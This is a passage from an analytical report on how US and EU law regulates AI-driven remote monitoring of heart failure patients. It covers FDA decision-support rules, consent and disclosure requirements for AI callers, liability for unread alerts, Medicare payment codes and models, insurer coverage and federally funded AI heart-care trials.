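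Urgency also affects whether the FDA regulates software. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble for a doctor to consider may avoid FDA enforcement, but the agency still oversees software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the FDA deleted an explicit condition about time-critical decisions. The FDA's examples show that such software is not exempt, although many readers took the deletion to mean that it was. A system like Sentinel, which can call for contact within 60 minutes, would therefore probably count as a device.

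How the FDA treats software's advice about medicines depends largely on who receives it. A recommendation that a cardiologist can inspect before deciding, as in ASSIST-HF, might qualify for the exemption. The 2026 guidance makes this easier, because the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But if the software tells Doreen herself to take another tablet, it fails the third condition, and a specific treatment suggestion also falls outside the policy for low-risk software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to devices for patients and caregivers.

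The case for the exemption is that a clinician who can see the software's reasoning can catch its mistakes, so a long FDA review would delay useful tools for little gain in safety. But the fourth condition requires only that the software let a clinician check its reasoning, and a busy clinician may not do so. The guidance is also non-binding, so a maker with a borderline product would be wise to ask the FDA directly.

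### Consent and disclosure

Telephone law applies to AI callers whether or not they are medical devices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A clinic therefore generally needs a patient's consent before using an AI caller to phone them. Under an earlier FCC order, patients who give a clinic their number generally consent to calls about their care, though they can withdraw that consent.

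People can sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. At $500 each, 15,000 calls without valid consent would cost $7.5 million. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, so a judge could disagree with the commission about AI voices or what counts as consent.

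Some states require AI callers to disclose that they are AI, which the 2024 ruling did not. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. In a phone call, the notice must come at the beginning and the end. The law exempts administrative messages, such as appointment reminders, and messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients about AI used in their care.

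Disclosure lets patients decide how far to trust what they hear, which is worth the minor inconvenience of hearing the notice twice in a short call. But Doreen also needs to know when a nurse will read her answer, which could matter more to her on a Friday night. A clinic could comply with California's labelling rule without telling her that.

### Stricter classes in Europe

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that only passes Doreen's message to a nurse would probably not be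 a medical device, but software that rates her breathlessness could be class IIb or III. So could software that recommends a diuretic dose, even if a cardiologist approves each change.

This gives patients more protection before a product reaches them, but makes small improvements slower and more expensive. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving some software into lower risk classes. Disclosure rules are simpler in Europe than in the United States. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers, in every member state, to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious.

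### When nobody reads the alert

If Doreen's alert goes unread all weekend and she is harmed, she would probably sue the clinic for negligence. She would have to show that the clinic owed her a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm. No American appeals court appears to have decided how these rules apply to an unread alert from an automated check-in.

A British case about waiting times gives some idea of how a court might reason. In 2010 a man with a head injury went to a London emergency department, where a receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours. A nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes, but he went home after 19 and later suffered permanent brain damage. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable for the misleading information. The decision doesn't bind American courts,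 but a text that promises a prompt call when nobody is on duty creates much the same danger.

Causation would often be the hardest part to prove. The clinic could argue that a faster response wouldn't have helped, citing Tele-HF, in which monitoring made no difference on average. That argument would be weak if Doreen had a build-up of fluid that a diuretic would have relieved, because an average result doesn't show what would have happened to her. The software records when it sent the alert, but if staff phoned a patient without logging the call, as may have happened in the Australian cancer centres, the clinic would have trouble proving it responded.

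A liability waiver may not protect a clinic. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a patient gave up the right to sue a hospital for negligence. An organisation also cannot easily blame its software for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot, although the case was a small claim about a fare, not an injury.

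If the software rated Doreen wrongly, she might also sue its maker. People injured by a defective product often don't have to prove negligence, but American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Responsibility is even less clear when a supplier withdraws, as happened in CHAT-AF. An American doctor who stops treating a patient without reasonable notice can be liable for abandonment, but no court appears to have extended that duty to a company that supplies automated calls. Federal privacy law generally requires a supplier to return or destroy patients' records when its contract ends, if feasible, but does not require it to keep calling patients. So the clinic would have to tell patients and find a replacement. Its contract with the supplier should require enough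 notice to do both, because patients may assume nothing is wrong if the calls stop.

### Paying for readings

Payment rules also affect which check-ins patients get. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for remote monitoring by the month. Until 2026, the billing code for supplying a device required readings on at least 16 days in 30. BEAT-HF patients sent their weight on about 16 days in 30, so a clinic with similar patients would often have fallen a day or two short and not been paid. The rule gave clinics a reason to chase readings even when patients didn't need to take them so often.

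A new Medicare billing code for 2026 covers 2 to 15 days of readings a month, according to ChronicCareIQ's *Key Care Management Updates from Medicare*. Health Recovery Solutions' *2026 RPM and CCM Reimbursement Codes and Payment Updates* reports that it pays $52.11 a month on average, the same as the code for 16 days or more. The new code suits stable patients who don't need daily checks. But a clinic earns the same amount, about $625 a year per patient, for two readings a month as for thirty, so it has little financial reason to collect more than two, even from patients who need closer monitoring.

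The readings must come from a connected device, so these codes wouldn't pay for texting patients to ask how they feel, or for having an AI caller ask them to read out a number. Another new code pays for the first 10 minutes of staff time in a month and requires at least one live conversation with the patient or a caregiver. Nurses in the heart failure calling pilot spent just over 10 minutes per patient per month on alerts. A clinic that automated all its conversations would have trouble billing for this code, because it pays for staff time.

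The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has proposed tighter rules, partly in response to reports from the government's inspector general. The *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (July 2026) would pay for monitoring only when a practice's own employees do it, and would require a visit at the start. CMS also thought that devices might now cost less than it had assumed.

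Many practices hire outside companies to do remote monitoring, and they objected to the federal proposal to stop paying for contractors' work. *States are betting millions on remote monitoring* (Landi, 2026) describes states investing heavily in monitoring for rural areas just as the proposal threatened the way many providers deliver it. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS kept the ban but delayed it from January 2027 to January 2029. Industry groups want to use the two years to find other ways of preventing fraud.

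Who employs the monitoring staff seems a poor guide to quality. BEAT-HF used a call centre separate from patients' own doctors and found no benefit. TIM-HF2, in Germany, also used a separate centre but did find a benefit, and its centre's doctors could change medicines themselves. A rule about who has the authority to treat patients would fit that evidence better than a rule about who employs the nurses.

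### Paying for results

ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year Medicare programme that began on 5 July 2026, pays for results instead of readings. When introducing the programme, CMS (2025) argued that payment hadn't kept pace with technology-based care. ACCESS covers conditions that include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression. RACmonitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms* gives January 2027 as the next start date for new participants.

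Participants get a fixed amount for each patient, and CMS withholds part of it until it sees the results. Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* explains that a participant earns full payment in 2026–2027 only if at least half of its patients meet all their required targets. If each patient had three targets and an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, about 51% would meet all three, just over the threshold. At 75%, about 42% would, which is too few. CMS can also cut the payment if patients get too many substitute services from other Medicare providers.

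This lets clinics use a text, an AI caller or a nurse, whichever works best. It also gives them a reason to act on bad readings, which BP Pal and payment per device lacked. The main weakness is how ACCESS measures improvement. CMS sets targets relative to each patient's starting point, and people who join with unusually high blood pressure tend to improve without help, as in BP Pal. Without a comparison group, ACCESS could reward a participant for that improvement. Participants may also prefer patients who seem likely to meet their targets.

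The FDA has linked a pilot called TEMPO to ACCESS. According to HFMA's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective Scalable Solutions* (2026), the pilot is meant to widen access to certain digital health devices while protecting patients. Early access could produce useful data on how the devices perform, but patients would use some of them before the evidence was complete.

### Insurers that want more evidence

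Some private insurers have decided that the evidence is too weak to justify paying for most remote monitoring. UnitedHealthcare planned to limit coverage from January 2026 to heart failure and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Its policy called other uses, including monitoring for diabetes, COPD and ordinary high blood pressure, "unproven and not medically necessary", according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare rolls back remote monitoring coverage for most chronic conditions*. Critics replied that this contradicted clinical guidelines and the direction of federal policy. Arizona Telemedicine Program's *Aetna's RPM and RTM Updates* reports that UnitedHealthcare then postponed the change until further notice.

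The policy would also have applied to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of ordinary Medicare. UnitedHealthcare argues that these plans can set their own criteria where Medicare's aren't fully established, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare delays new remote physiologic monitoring coverage policy*. Two people with the same illness could therefore get different monitoring depending on which kind of Medicare they chose.

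UnitedHealthcare's list of covered conditions follows the evidence only loosely. It has good reason to leave out COPD, where trials of monitoring have mostly been disappointing. But it would cover heart failure, for which Tele-HF and BEAT-HF found no benefit, and not high blood pressure, which home readings helped British doctors treat. Cigna's list includes heart failure, COPD and diabetes, so insurers looking at much the same research have reached different conclusions. Covering programmes in which someone can change the patient's treatment, whatever the diagnosis, would be easier to defend.

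### ADVOCATE and the Duke consortium

The American government is also paying for new evidence through ADVOCATE, a 39-month programme run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical technology. The programme aims to produce the first FDA-authorised AI agents that can provide specialist heart failure care around the clock, using wearable monitors and health records.

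Hodson cites a finding that 1,454 of 3,143 American counties (46%) have no practising cardiologist. Hodson also reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four main types of heart failure medicine.

Atman Health, one of the developers, plans to start with a single-centre study in "shadow mode", in which the software makes recommendations without controlling anyone's care. The company intends to ask the FDA at month 12 for permission to test the system as an experimental device. By month 24 it aims to apply for authorisation through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. If the months are counted from the announcement in September 2026, those dates would fall around September 2027 and September 2028, and the programme would end around December 2029.

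A consortium called SYMPHONY, led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute with the American Heart Association, will test AI agents for heart failure. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* says the consortium includes five large health systems with large rural populations, along with rural clinics, patients and caregivers. The consortium plans to evaluate the tools in everyday care and build a national framework for assessing them. Manesh Patel, the project's technical lead, says AI has brought medicine "great promise but little proof" and wants the tools tested as rigorously as drugs.

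As with Sentinel, agreement with clinicians in shadow mode won't show whether patients do better. Atman Health plans to seek authorisation about a year after asking to run a trial. Even a trial as large as TIM-HF2 only just detected a difference in about that time, so Atman Health's first application will probably have to rely more on medicine doses, blood tests and side effects than on deaths.
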